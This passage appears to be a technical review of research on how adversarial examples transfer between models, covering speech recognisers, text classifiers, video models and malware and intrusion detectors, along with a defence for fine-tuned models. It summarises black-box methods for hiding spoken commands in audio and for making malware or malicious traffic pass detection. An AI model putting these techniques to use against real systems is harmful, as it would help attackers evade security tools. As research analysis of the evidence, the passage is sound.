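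To test this, they attacked version 0.1.0 of DeepSpeech with Carlini and Wagner's method, but added a noise model and a filter that kept frequencies between 200 and 4,000 Hz. They hid each of ten phrases in a two-second clip of a song and saved an example every ten iterations. Five of the phrases transferred. The table shows how many of the examples that fooled the substitute also fooled a later version of DeepSpeech and Microsoft's speech service.

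| Phrase | Fooled the substitute | Fooled DeepSpeech 0.2.0 | Fooled Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| "where is my car" | 141 | 140 | 120 |
| "how is the weather" | 78 | 13 | 75 |
| "open the front door" | 59 | 10 | 13 |
| "open the website" | 69 | 0 | 30 |
| "turn off the light" | 92 | 0 | 87 |

Four of the five phrases transferred better to Microsoft's unknown model than to the later version of DeepSpeech. This suggests that transfer depends on the content of the perturbation as well as on how similar the two models are.

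However, the examples for each phrase were successive versions of one attack, so the counts overstate the amount of evidence. Chen and colleagues also used a lenient test, counting an example as a success if the phrase appeared among DeepSpeech's ten most likely transcriptions or Microsoft's top five. The lenient test can't explain the whole difference from the earlier result, because Abdullah and colleagues had also checked the top ten and found nothing.

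The perturbation's loudness may explain more of the transfer. The signal-to-noise ratio ranged from about 4 to 12 decibels, which means the perturbation's amplitude was between a quarter and two thirds of the song's. A perturbation that loud may contain something close to real speech. Chen and colleagues don't report results for the same attack without the noise model and filter, so their experiment shows that targeted transfer is possible but not that overfitting caused the earlier failures.

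They found a plausible way for a perturbation to overfit. A recogniser trained with the CTC loss can output a word even if its characters are far too close together. In some of their examples, "weather" lasted only about 120 milliseconds, much faster than anyone could say it. Other recognisers may not recognise the word in such an unnatural signal. Examples made from two-second clips transferred better than those made from four-second clips, and their timing of the word was closer to that of synthetic speech.

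In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues attacked Kaldi, an open-source recogniser, with an existing method that uses momentum. For two phrases, they made examples that fooled both Google's and Microsoft's services.

Using several substitutes is another way to reduce overfitting. *Zero-Query Adversarial Attack on Black-box Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2024) optimises each perturbation on several different recognisers at once. It reports 100% success without querying the targets, which included commercial voice-controlled devices. The success rates for two earlier attacks were about 30% and 50%. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) instead alters a pretrained model's internal features of the speech, then turns them back into sound. This attack also needs only a public substitute, but it aims to cause any error rather than produce a chosen phrase.

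### What pretraining changes

Olivier, Abdullah and Raj (2022), in *Watch What You Pretrain For*, achieved targeted transfer with much quieter perturbations. They attacked self-supervised recognisers, which first learn from unlabelled speech, typically by predicting hidden parts of a recording. Developers then fine-tune them on transcribed speech. The best known is wav2vec 2.0. Another, HuBERT, has almost the same architecture but a different pretraining task.

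Olivier and colleagues took 85 recordings of three to seven seconds and assigned each a random sentence of similar length as its target. They optimised the perturbation on wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT together for 10,000 steps, and kept the version that worked best on a third pretrained model. The signal-to-noise ratio was about 30 decibels, so the perturbation's amplitude was about 3% of the speech's.

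They also left dropout on during the attack. Dropout randomly disables parts of a network, and developers normally use it only in training. With dropout off, the attack succeeded faster on the substitute but no longer transferred.

The table gives results for some of the targets. Targeted success is one minus the word error rate against the chosen sentence, so 50% means roughly half the words were right, not that half the attacks produced the full sentence. Untargeted success is the word error rate against what the speaker said, capped at 100%.

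| Target | Source of pretraining speech | Targeted success | Untargeted success |
|---|---|---|---|
| HuBERT XLarge | Same as the substitutes | 80.9% | 100% |
| wav2vec 2.0 Base | Similar audiobooks | 55.7% | 100% |
| WavLM Base | Wider mix of sources | 21.7% | 100% |
| wav2vec 2.0 Large | Different collection | 19.7% | 100% |
| SpeechBrain transformer | No pretraining | 6.5% | 90.6% |
| SpeechBrain CRDNN, which includes a recurrent layer | No pretraining | 5.9% | 86.4% |

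Six of the eight self-supervised targets scored between 50% and 81% on the targeted measure. All six were trained on the same audiobook recordings as the substitutes, or on similar ones. The four targets without self-supervised pretraining scored below 8%, although the untargeted attack still ruined most of their transcriptions.

These targets differed in other ways too, so Olivier and colleagues compared versions of wav2vec 2.0 with and without pretraining. They measured success by character, and a rate below about 20% means the attack essentially failed. Success ranged from 25% to 47% for attacks transferred between pretrained models fine-tuned on 960 hours of speech, but was at most about 11% between a pretrained model and one trained from scratch.

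The models trained from scratch were less accurate, which could have affected the comparison. But a pretrained model fine-tuned on only ten hours of speech had about the same word error rate as the smaller model trained from scratch, roughly 11%. When Olivier and colleagues attacked both through a larger pretrained model, they reached 43% on the pretrained target and 11% on the one trained from scratch. Pretraining therefore mattered even at equal accuracy. It wasn't sufficient, though, because attacks made on the model fine-tuned on ten hours transferred poorly to the larger models.

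Self-supervised learning is not strictly necessary for transfer, since attacks transferred well between the small digit recognisers without it. Olivier and colleagues claim at one point that it is necessary, and they originally described it as the main cause of the transfer they found. The 2023 conference version, *Transferable Adversarial Perturbations between Self-Supervised Speech Recognition Models*, calls it "a major cause" instead.

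Their explanation is that an attack meant to produce a specific sentence needs the substitute and the target model to rely on many of the same features. There are around $10^{26}$ possible sequences of five English words, so a sentence is a far narrower target than one of ten image labels. Two recognisers trained only to transcribe can use different cues, because speech contains many redundant ones. A model that also has to predict hidden stretches of audio must learn more of these cues, so two such models probably share more features.

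Two experiments support the first half of this explanation. In one, the attacker only had to make a recogniser add the word "But" to the start of its transcription. These attacks transferred between five small Conformers with no self-supervised pretraining 18% of the time on average. In the other, an attack on CIFAR-10 images had to control the order of the top few labels. Transfer fell from over 30% to about 10% as the number of controlled labels grew, while success on the substitute stayed above 95%. Olivier and colleagues didn't measure feature overlap directly, so the second half remains a hypothesis.

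### Fine-tuned copies of the same model

Abdullah and colleagues had predicted an exception to their result. They thought examples might transfer between a pretrained model and its fine-tuned copy, because fine-tuning changes the model only slightly. Olivier and Raj (2022), in *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks*, tested pairs of recognisers that differed in what they had in common. They used PGD at 25 decibels for the untargeted attack and Carlini and Wagner's method for the targeted one. In the last column of the table, a lower number means a more successful attack.

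| Substitute and target | Shared besides training data | Word error rate, untargeted | Word error rate against the chosen sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM encoder to LSTM encoder-decoder | The encoder's weights | 121% | 86% |
| Transformer encoder to LSTM encoder-decoder | Nothing | 14% | 96% |
| LSTM encoder to transformer encoder-decoder | Nothing | 34% | 108% |
| wav2vec 2.0 Base to another fine-tuned Base | The pretrained weights | 80% | 48% |
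| wav2vec 2.0 Base to Large | The pretraining method | 46% | 91% |
| wav2vec 2.0 Large to Base | The pretraining method | 37% | 63% |

The untargeted attack transferred between models that shared an encoder, but the targeted attack did not. Both attacks transferred between models that shared pretrained weights, although the targeted attack still got about half the words wrong. In the last two rows, some transfer remained between models that had the same kind of pretraining but different weights.

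Another attack gave clearer evidence that shared weights help attacks transfer. Olivier and Raj perturbed recordings to change the internal representation of the pretrained wav2vec 2.0 Base model, without using transcriptions or a fine-tuned recogniser. At 20 decibels, this raised the word error rates of two recognisers fine-tuned from that model to 82% and 96%. The word error rate of the Large version, which has different weights, reached only 10%.

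*TransferBreaker* (Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues, 2026) studied this risk on a larger scale. Many organisations fine-tune a public recogniser on their own speech data and keep the result private. Nafez and colleagues fine-tuned four public models, including two versions of OpenAI's Whisper, on Polish, Portuguese and Arabic. They crafted untargeted perturbations on the public models, at a signal-to-noise ratio of at least 27 decibels, without ever querying the fine-tuned ones.

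The perturbations raised the fine-tuned models' average word error rate from 16.4% to 92.6%. The average on the public models was 136%, so fine-tuning offered some protection, but far too little to be useful. Whisper was trained on transcribed speech, not by self-supervision, yet its fine-tuned versions averaged 88%. Untargeted attacks can therefore transfer through shared weights even without self-supervised pretraining.

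Nafez and colleagues' defence, also called TransferBreaker, changes how the developer fine-tunes the model. It minimises

$$L(f_t(x), y) + \lambda_1 L(f_t(x+\delta), y) + \frac{\lambda_2}{d}\,\|h_t(x+\delta) - h_b(x)\|_2^2 .$$

Here $f_t$ is the private model, $y$ is the correct transcription, and $h_t$ and $h_b$ are the internal representations of the private and public models, each with $d$ entries. The constants $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ weight the terms. The first term keeps ordinary transcription accurate, and the second trains the model on adversarial examples. The third keeps the private model's representation of an altered recording close to the public model's representation of the clean one.

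The perturbation $\delta$ comes from the public model alone half the time, and from a mixture of both models' gradients the rest of the time. The perturbations from the public model alone make the private model less sensitive in the direction of the public model's gradient, which is the direction that matters for transfer when the perturbation is small.

When attackers used the public model unmodified, the defence reduced the average word error rate to 27.8%, compared with 42.8% for ordinary adversarial training. On unaltered speech, the rate rose from 16.4% to 18.9%. But an attacker who knows about the defence can apply it to the public model, using other data, and craft examples on the modified model. In tests on Polish and Portuguese with three of the models, this raised the average word error rate from 24% under the simpler attack to 43%.

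### How much does recurrence matter?

The strongest evidence that recurrence hinders transfer is still the rise from 42% to 88% in the digit experiment. The results for larger recognisers are less clear. DeepSpeech is recurrent and wav2letter isn't, but both had a targeted transfer rate of 0%. In Olivier and colleagues' experiment, the partly recurrent CRDNN and the transformer without pretraining resisted the targeted attack about equally, and the untargeted attack badly degraded the transcriptions of both. If recurrence were the main obstacle, the CRDNN should have resisted the attacks much better than the transformer.

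The CRDNN result also shows that non-recurrent substitutes can disrupt a recurrent target. The attack raised the CRDNN's word error rate from 2.9% to 86.4%, whereas the transformer substitute in Olivier and Raj's experiment raised the LSTM's only from 5% to 14%. The attack on the CRDNN was quieter, but it used two large pretrained substitutes and 100 times as many steps. The choice of attack can therefore matter more than whether the target is recurrent.

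LSTMs can also be harder to control even when the attacker has full access. Olivier and Raj's direct targeted attack succeeded on every recording they tried with the transformers and wav2vec 2.0 models, but on only 66% and 91% with the two LSTMs, where it also needed louder perturbations. PGD, however, disrupted the LSTMs more easily than the transformers. A targeted attack may therefore fail to transfer to an LSTM partly because the LSTM is hard to control, and not just because the substitute is a poor match.

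None of these comparisons keeps the substitute fixed and changes only whether the target is recurrent. The digit recognisers would allow such a comparison, because the recurrent and convolutional versions are about the same size and were trained on the same data. But Abdullah and colleagues transferred examples only between copies of the same version.

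## Does the substitute need the target's architecture?

A substitute doesn't need the target's architecture, although a close match often helps. The clearest evidence comes from experiments that transfer attacks between recurrent and convolutional models, which the speech experiment on digit recognisers did not do. *On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier* (Yuan, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) tested this kind of transfer on news articles, and *Sparse Adversarial Video Attacks with Spatial Transformations* (Mu, Soriano Marcolino and colleagues, 2021) tested it on videos of people's actions. *Generic Black-Box End-to-End Attack Against State of the Art API Call Based...* (Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues, 2017) used a recurrent substitute to attack many kinds of malware detector. The table shows how often the attacks fooled each target.

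| Target | Recurrent substitute | Convolutional substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Text, LSTM | 44.8% (LSTM) | 34.3% |
| Text, convolutional | 35.3% (LSTM) | 44.2% |
| Video, LSTM | 85.3% (GRU), 41.4% (simple recurrent) | 52.2% (Inception-v3), 54.6% (I3D) |
| Video, GRU | 84.8% (LSTM), 56.0% (simple recurrent) | 51.1% (Inception-v3), 49.6% (I3D) |
| Video, Inception-v3 | 24.4% (LSTM), 31.0% (GRU) | 37.8% (I3D) |
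| Video, I3D | 10.1% (LSTM), 8.6% (GRU) | 14.1% (Inception-v3) |
| Malware, GRU | 100% (GRU) | Not tested |
| Malware, convolutional | 100% (GRU) | Not tested |

Within each task, the best substitute usually had the same type of architecture as the target, but adversarial examples made with convolutional substitutes still fooled recurrent targets a third to a half of the time. Success rates aren't comparable across tasks because the attacks and their limits differ.

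### Text classifiers

Yuan and colleagues trained 63 text classifiers on the same data. Sixty were LSTMs, bidirectional LSTMs and convolutional networks, which differed in depth and in how they represented the text. The other three were pretrained transformers from the BERT family. For each substitute, Yuan and colleagues attacked 1,000 test texts by replacing words with synonyms, then tried 500 of the successful examples on the other models. Any wrong label counted as a success.

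One attack, PWWS, replaces words one at a time, choosing those that most affect the model's prediction. The other is a genetic algorithm that combines and mutates many altered versions of a text. Neither attack uses gradients, so vanishing gradients can't have made the LSTMs worse substitutes. For the same reason, the results can't show whether a convolutional substitute fixes the vanishing gradient problem.

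The next table compares how well PWWS attacks on news articles transfer within and between kinds of model. Each within-kind figure is an average over the two kinds, and each between-kind figure is an average over the two directions.

| Kinds of model | Within each kind | Between them | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM and bidirectional LSTM | 43.4% | 39.1% | 4 points |
| LSTM and convolutional | 44.5% | 34.8% | 10 points |
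| LSTM and BERT family | 42.2% | 27.4% | 15 points |
| Convolutional and BERT family | 41.9% | 25.9% | 16 points |
| Word-based and character-based | 42.2% | 23.8% | 18 points |

Recurrence doesn't explain this pattern. Attacks transferred slightly less well between convolutional networks and transformers, neither of which is recurrent, than between LSTMs and transformers. Attacks from BERT-family substitutes fooled LSTM and convolutional targets at nearly the same rate, 35.7% and 34.8%. The way a model splits up text affected transfer more than whether it was recurrent.

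In a more controlled comparison, Yuan and colleagues changed one property of the substitute at a time. Their baseline was the transfer between two copies of each target trained from different random starting weights. Under PWWS, changing the architecture lowered transfer by 20 percentage points on news articles and 15 on film reviews, while switching between words and characters lowered it by about 29 points on both. Under the genetic algorithm, changing the architecture lowered transfer by only 2 points. The effect of a mismatched architecture therefore depends heavily on the attack, and Yuan and colleagues don't explain why.

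### What transfers when the input is made of words

In audio, the substitute and target share an input space, so their gradients can be compared and a larger perturbation budget can make up for poor alignment. Between text models, only the choice of words carries over. Each word-based model has its own embedding table, so the same swap moves the input by a different vector in each, and the attacker can't slightly increase the size of a swap to compensate.

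A news headline beginning with "Storage" shows how this choice can affect word-based and character-based models differently. Yuan and colleagues measured the effect of replacing that word with each of eight alternatives. In each of the twelve word-based models they plotted, five of the eight, including "entrepot" and "storehouse", had the same effect. The models probably read all five as the same "unknown" symbol because their vocabulary lacked these words. A character-based model can still tell them apart, which may be one reason attacks transferred poorly between the two types of model.

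Some of the transfer comes from patterns in the training data. Yuan and colleagues used an ensemble of six models to derive word-replacement rules, such as changing "flaws" to "flaw" in a positive review. They applied the rules without querying the targets, changing up to 30% of the words. The rules succeeded on an average of 69.0% of news articles and 87.7% of film reviews across all 63 models, compared with 69.1% and 92.0% for attacking each model directly with PWWS.

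They then made rules from the training data alone, based on how strongly each word was associated with each label. These rules needed no substitute model, yet succeeded on 39.6% of news articles and 79.0% of film reviews. Against the LSTMs, they succeeded on 45.1% and 87.3%. A high transfer rate between two text classifiers is therefore weak evidence that their architectures work alike, because both may have learned the same word associations.

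A further test asked models to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The rules, again from an ensemble of six, fooled an LSTM-based model 72.4% of the time, an attention-based model 73.8% and a transformer 68.4%. None of these three models was used to produce the rules. A direct attack called TextFooler had similar success rates, from 67.7% to 75.8%.

*Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) allows a rough comparison between changing the architecture and changing the training data. It used an LSTM trained on film reviews to find triggers, short phrases that cause errors when added to many different texts. The triggers lowered accuracy by 14% to 51% for a BERT classifier trained on the same reviews, and by 18% to 34% for an LSTM with the original design but trained on a different set of reviews. Keeping the same architecture therefore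 did not guarantee better transfer.

### Video models with a shared front end

Mu and colleagues attacked 40-frame videos from UCF101, a dataset with 101 kinds of action. Their attack adds noise and slightly distorts the picture, and any wrong label counts as a success. In the transfer experiment, it altered seven frames.

The three recurrent targets were a simple recurrent network, an LSTM and a GRU. All three took as input features that Inception-v3, a convolutional network, extracted from the frames. Mu and colleagues paired them with two purely convolutional classifiers, Inception-v3 itself and I3D. I3D's filters span several frames.

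The paper describes each row of its transfer table as a substitute, but its discussion of the results fits the numbers only if each row is a target. For example, it calls I3D the hardest model to fool by transfer, which is true of I3D's row but not of its column. The figures given here follow the discussion and treat rows as targets. If the rows were substitutes, convolutional substitutes would have fooled the LSTM only 10% to 24% of the time. The transfer rate between the LSTM and the GRU is about 85% under either reading.

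Adversarial examples from the simple recurrent network fooled the LSTM 41.4% of the time, less often than examples from either convolutional model. So sharing recurrence and extracted features with the target wasn't enough to make a good substitute. The LSTM and GRU both have gates, which may have led them to respond to similar changes in the features.

The LSTM and GRU both take their features from Inception-v3, which complicates the comparison, as the shared layer design of WaveRNN and WaveCNN did. A perturbation that distorts those features reaches both models in the same form, before any recurrence. Transfer also depended on the attack: with the earlier method of Wei and colleagues, adversarial examples made on the LSTM or GRU fooled the other model at rates of 64% and 79%, rather than 85%.

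The target's accuracy may also affect the fooling rate. The simple recurrent network was the easiest target, with fooling rates of 64% to 100%, which Mu and colleagues attribute to its low accuracy. It reached 65% accuracy in training, compared with 73% for the GRU. The transfer table gives no error rates for unaltered videos, so the target might have mislabelled some of the "fooled" videos even without the attack.

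A model could also resist transferred examples and still be easy to attack directly. I3D was the hardest target for transferred examples, but a direct attack that altered one well-chosen frame fooled it on 99.9% of the videos. The same attack fooled the LSTM on 57.2%.

Mu and colleagues chose that frame by trying different frames and comparing the resulting losses, so the choice didn't depend on the size of the gradient at each frame. For the LSTM, the search tended to select frames near the beginning. Always attacking the first frame succeeded 56.2% of the time, almost as often as attacking a chosen frame. This agrees with the results of Wei and colleagues' direct attacks on the start of a video.

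### Malware detectors

Some malware detectors classify a program by its sequence of API calls, which are requests to the operating system, for instance to open a file. Both studies below tried to make such a detector label malware as harmless. They only inserted extra calls, because removing one might break the program.

Hu and Tan (2017), in *Black-Box Attacks against RNN based Malware Detection Algorithms*, trained two recurrent networks together, a generator and a substitute. The generator processes the malware's API calls in order and can insert another call after each one. The substitute, a bidirectional LSTM with attention, learns to reproduce the target's labels for the generator's output and for harmless programs. The generator learns to produce sequences that the substitute classifies as harmless.

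Choosing a call is a discrete decision with no useful derivative, so during training Hu and Tan use Gumbel-Softmax to replace each choice with a smooth mixture of the possible calls. The substitute's gradient can then reach the generator, which outputs real calls in the finished attack.

The six targets were all LSTMs, trained on different programs from those the attacker used. They differed in whether they were bidirectional and in how they combined their states. For five of them, the attack reduced the detection rate from 91–94% to at most 3%. For the plain LSTM, which uses only its last state, the rate fell to 12%.

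Hu and Tan attribute the plain LSTM's better result to a substitute that fitted it less well. The readout may explain the poor fit, since a substitute with attention may have relied on early calls that the plain LSTM no longer retained. Matching the substitute's architecture exactly made little difference. The target that did so kept a detection rate of 3.0%, slightly higher than four of the others.

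These results come from only 180 programs, including about 25 malware programs in the test set. Each of those 25 is about 4% of the test malware, so a reported detection rate such as 0.51% can't be a simple share of programs. Hu and Tan report no test with randomly inserted calls, and they left transfer between recurrent and convolutional models to future work.

Rosenberg and colleagues took up part of that question with a much larger dataset of 500,000 files, half of them malware. Their substitute was a small GRU. They grew its training set from 70 samples to 2,240 and used the target to label the samples, much as Papernot and colleagues had done with images. The attack then inserted calls at random positions, using the signs of the substitute's gradient to choose each call.

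| Target | Accuracy before the attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Simple recurrent network | 97.9% | 100% |
| GRU | 97.3% | 100% |
| LSTM | 98.3% | 99.99% |
| Bidirectional LSTM | 97.9% | 93.5% |
| Convolutional network | 96.4% | 100% |
| Fully connected network | 94.7% | 95.7% |
| Random forest | 98.9% | 99.4% |
| Support vector machine | 86.2% | 70.9% |

The recurrent substitute worked as well against the convolutional network as against another GRU, and better than against the bidirectional LSTM. It was less successful against support vector machines, which Rosenberg and colleagues attribute to decision boundaries that differ more from the substitute's. That may be right, but a random forest is also very different from a GRU, and the attack succeeded on 99.4% of the malware the forest had detected.

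These rates overstate transfer, however, because the attack kept adding calls until the target itself gave the wrong label, and Rosenberg and colleagues trained a new substitute for each target. Random changes alone fooled the fully connected network 50.3% of the time. Because so many rates are near 100%, the number of inserted calls is a better measure of difficulty. The convolutional network needed about a third as many calls as the GRU, and the fully connected network needed three times as many as the GRU. These counts again give no sign that a recurrent substitute works best against recurrent targets.

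### Network traffic

Intrusion detectors read records of network traffic in order, which suits recurrent models. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *TEAM*, attacked simple recurrent networks, LSTMs and GRUs, but no convolutional models. They trained each substitute on half the target's training data. The attack was targeted, because it had to make the detector label malicious records as normal traffic.

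The standard attacks that Liu and colleagues ran for comparison gave the most informative results. The table shows how successful PGD was on "probe" traffic, which scans a network for weaknesses.

| Substitute | Simple recurrent target | LSTM target | GRU target |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (unaltered traffic) | 39.9% | 18.4% | 36.7% |
| Simple recurrent | 62.5% | 66.7% | 66.6% |
| LSTM | 84.2% | 70.0% | 80.7% |
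| GRU | 91.6% | 95.2% | 98.0% |

The GRU was the best substitute for all three targets, and the simple recurrent network was the worst, even against another simple recurrent network. With the C&W attack, the LSTM was the best substitute for all three, at 64% to 67%. In both cases, the choice of substitute mattered more than whether its architecture matched the target's. This fits Demontis and colleagues' finding that some models are better substitutes in general, but Liu and colleagues didn't measure gradient alignment or the variability of the loss.

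Liu and colleagues' own method, TEAM, trains a network to rewrite the parts of each record that they consider unnecessary to its function. It succeeded on nearly 100% of the probe traffic with every pair of models. They placed few constraints on the size of these changes, so the success rates are weak evidence of how well small perturbations would work.

TEAM also modifies the substitute. Liu and colleagues argue that a substitute trained on part of the data remembers past records differently from the target, and they correct for this by multiplying its recurrent weights by a constant $c$. For a simple recurrent network,

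$$s_t = \tanh(c\,W s_{t-1} + U x_t).$$

Adding the constant raised the share of probe traffic on which examples crafted on the GRU fooled the LSTM from 35.1% to 100%. For several other pairs of models, the attack reached 100% without the constant.

The explanation is less convincing than the result. The constant is present during both training and the attack, so training could cancel it by learning a smaller $W$. The constant doesn't let the simple recurrent network compute anything new, but it affects where training starts and how quickly the effective weights $cW$ change. A vanishing gradient is also an unlikely reason for the improvement because the sequences had only eight steps.

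Recurrence did let the attacker cause errors on records that hadn't been altered. Liu and colleagues altered the first six records in a sequence and left the last two unchanged. The recurrent detectors sometimes mislabelled the unchanged records too. This mislabelling increased by up to 95.57%, although the effect was weak for some kinds of traffic. If a detector classifies each record separately, changes to one record can't affect the label of another.

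### State-space models

Mamba and its relatives are recurrent, but much of the design of their image versions comes from other models. Vision Mamba (Vim) has nearly the same layout as ViT, a transformer that divides an image into patches, but Vim uses Mamba blocks instead of transformer blocks. These process the patches in both directions, which should reduce the recency bias of a one-way model.

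*Understanding Robustness of Visual State Space Models for Image Classification* (2024) paired Vim with transformer models and attacked each model in a pair using the other's gradients. At every model size, Vim's examples transferred best to DeiT, followed by ViT. A model with a recurrent layer can therefore still be closely matched with a transformer. DeiT and ViT have almost the same architecture but were trained differently, so the gap between them probably comes from training.

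*Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models* (2026) tested transfer from three source models to convolutional networks, transformers and state-space models. Its attack queries a model and uses the outputs to search for natural-looking changes to an image. The resulting images transferred to all three kinds of target more reliably than those from other query-based attacks. Because the comparison is between attacks, it doesn't show how much the state-space layers themselves affect transfer.

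### Separating recurrence from everything else

Recurrence doesn't consistently predict transfer in these experiments. But none of the main comparisons tests both recurrent and non-recurrent models as substitute and target while keeping the training data, input features and accuracy the same.

| Study | Training data | Input features | Accuracy | Both kinds on both sides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | Same | Same in the controlled comparison | Not matched | Yes |
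| Mu and colleagues | Same videos, different pretraining | Shared by the recurrent models only | Not matched | Yes |
| Hu and Tan | Different programs | Same | Similar across targets | No, all recurrent |
| Rosenberg and colleagues | Substitute learns from the target's labels | Same | Not matched | No, recurrent substitute only |
| Liu and colleagues | Substitute has half | Same | Not matched | No, all recurrent |

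Yuan and colleagues come closest to isolating the effect of architecture. They subtract each target's baseline to correct for how easily it is fooled in general, which removes part of the effect of accuracy. But their averages for changing architecture combine switches between recurrent and convolutional models with switches between one-way and bidirectional LSTMs.

The video models would allow a cleaner test. A researcher could fix the Inception-v3 features, then train an LSTM and a convolutional network that spans the frames to classify them with the same accuracy. The researcher would craft adversarial examples on each model and test them on newly trained copies of both. If recurrence makes a target harder to fool, the LSTM copies should resist both sets of examples better than the convolutional copies do. If only the match between the models matters, each set should work best on copies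 of the model it came from. To include the vanishing gradient, the LSTM should label the video from its last state alone, and the attacks should change only the early frames.
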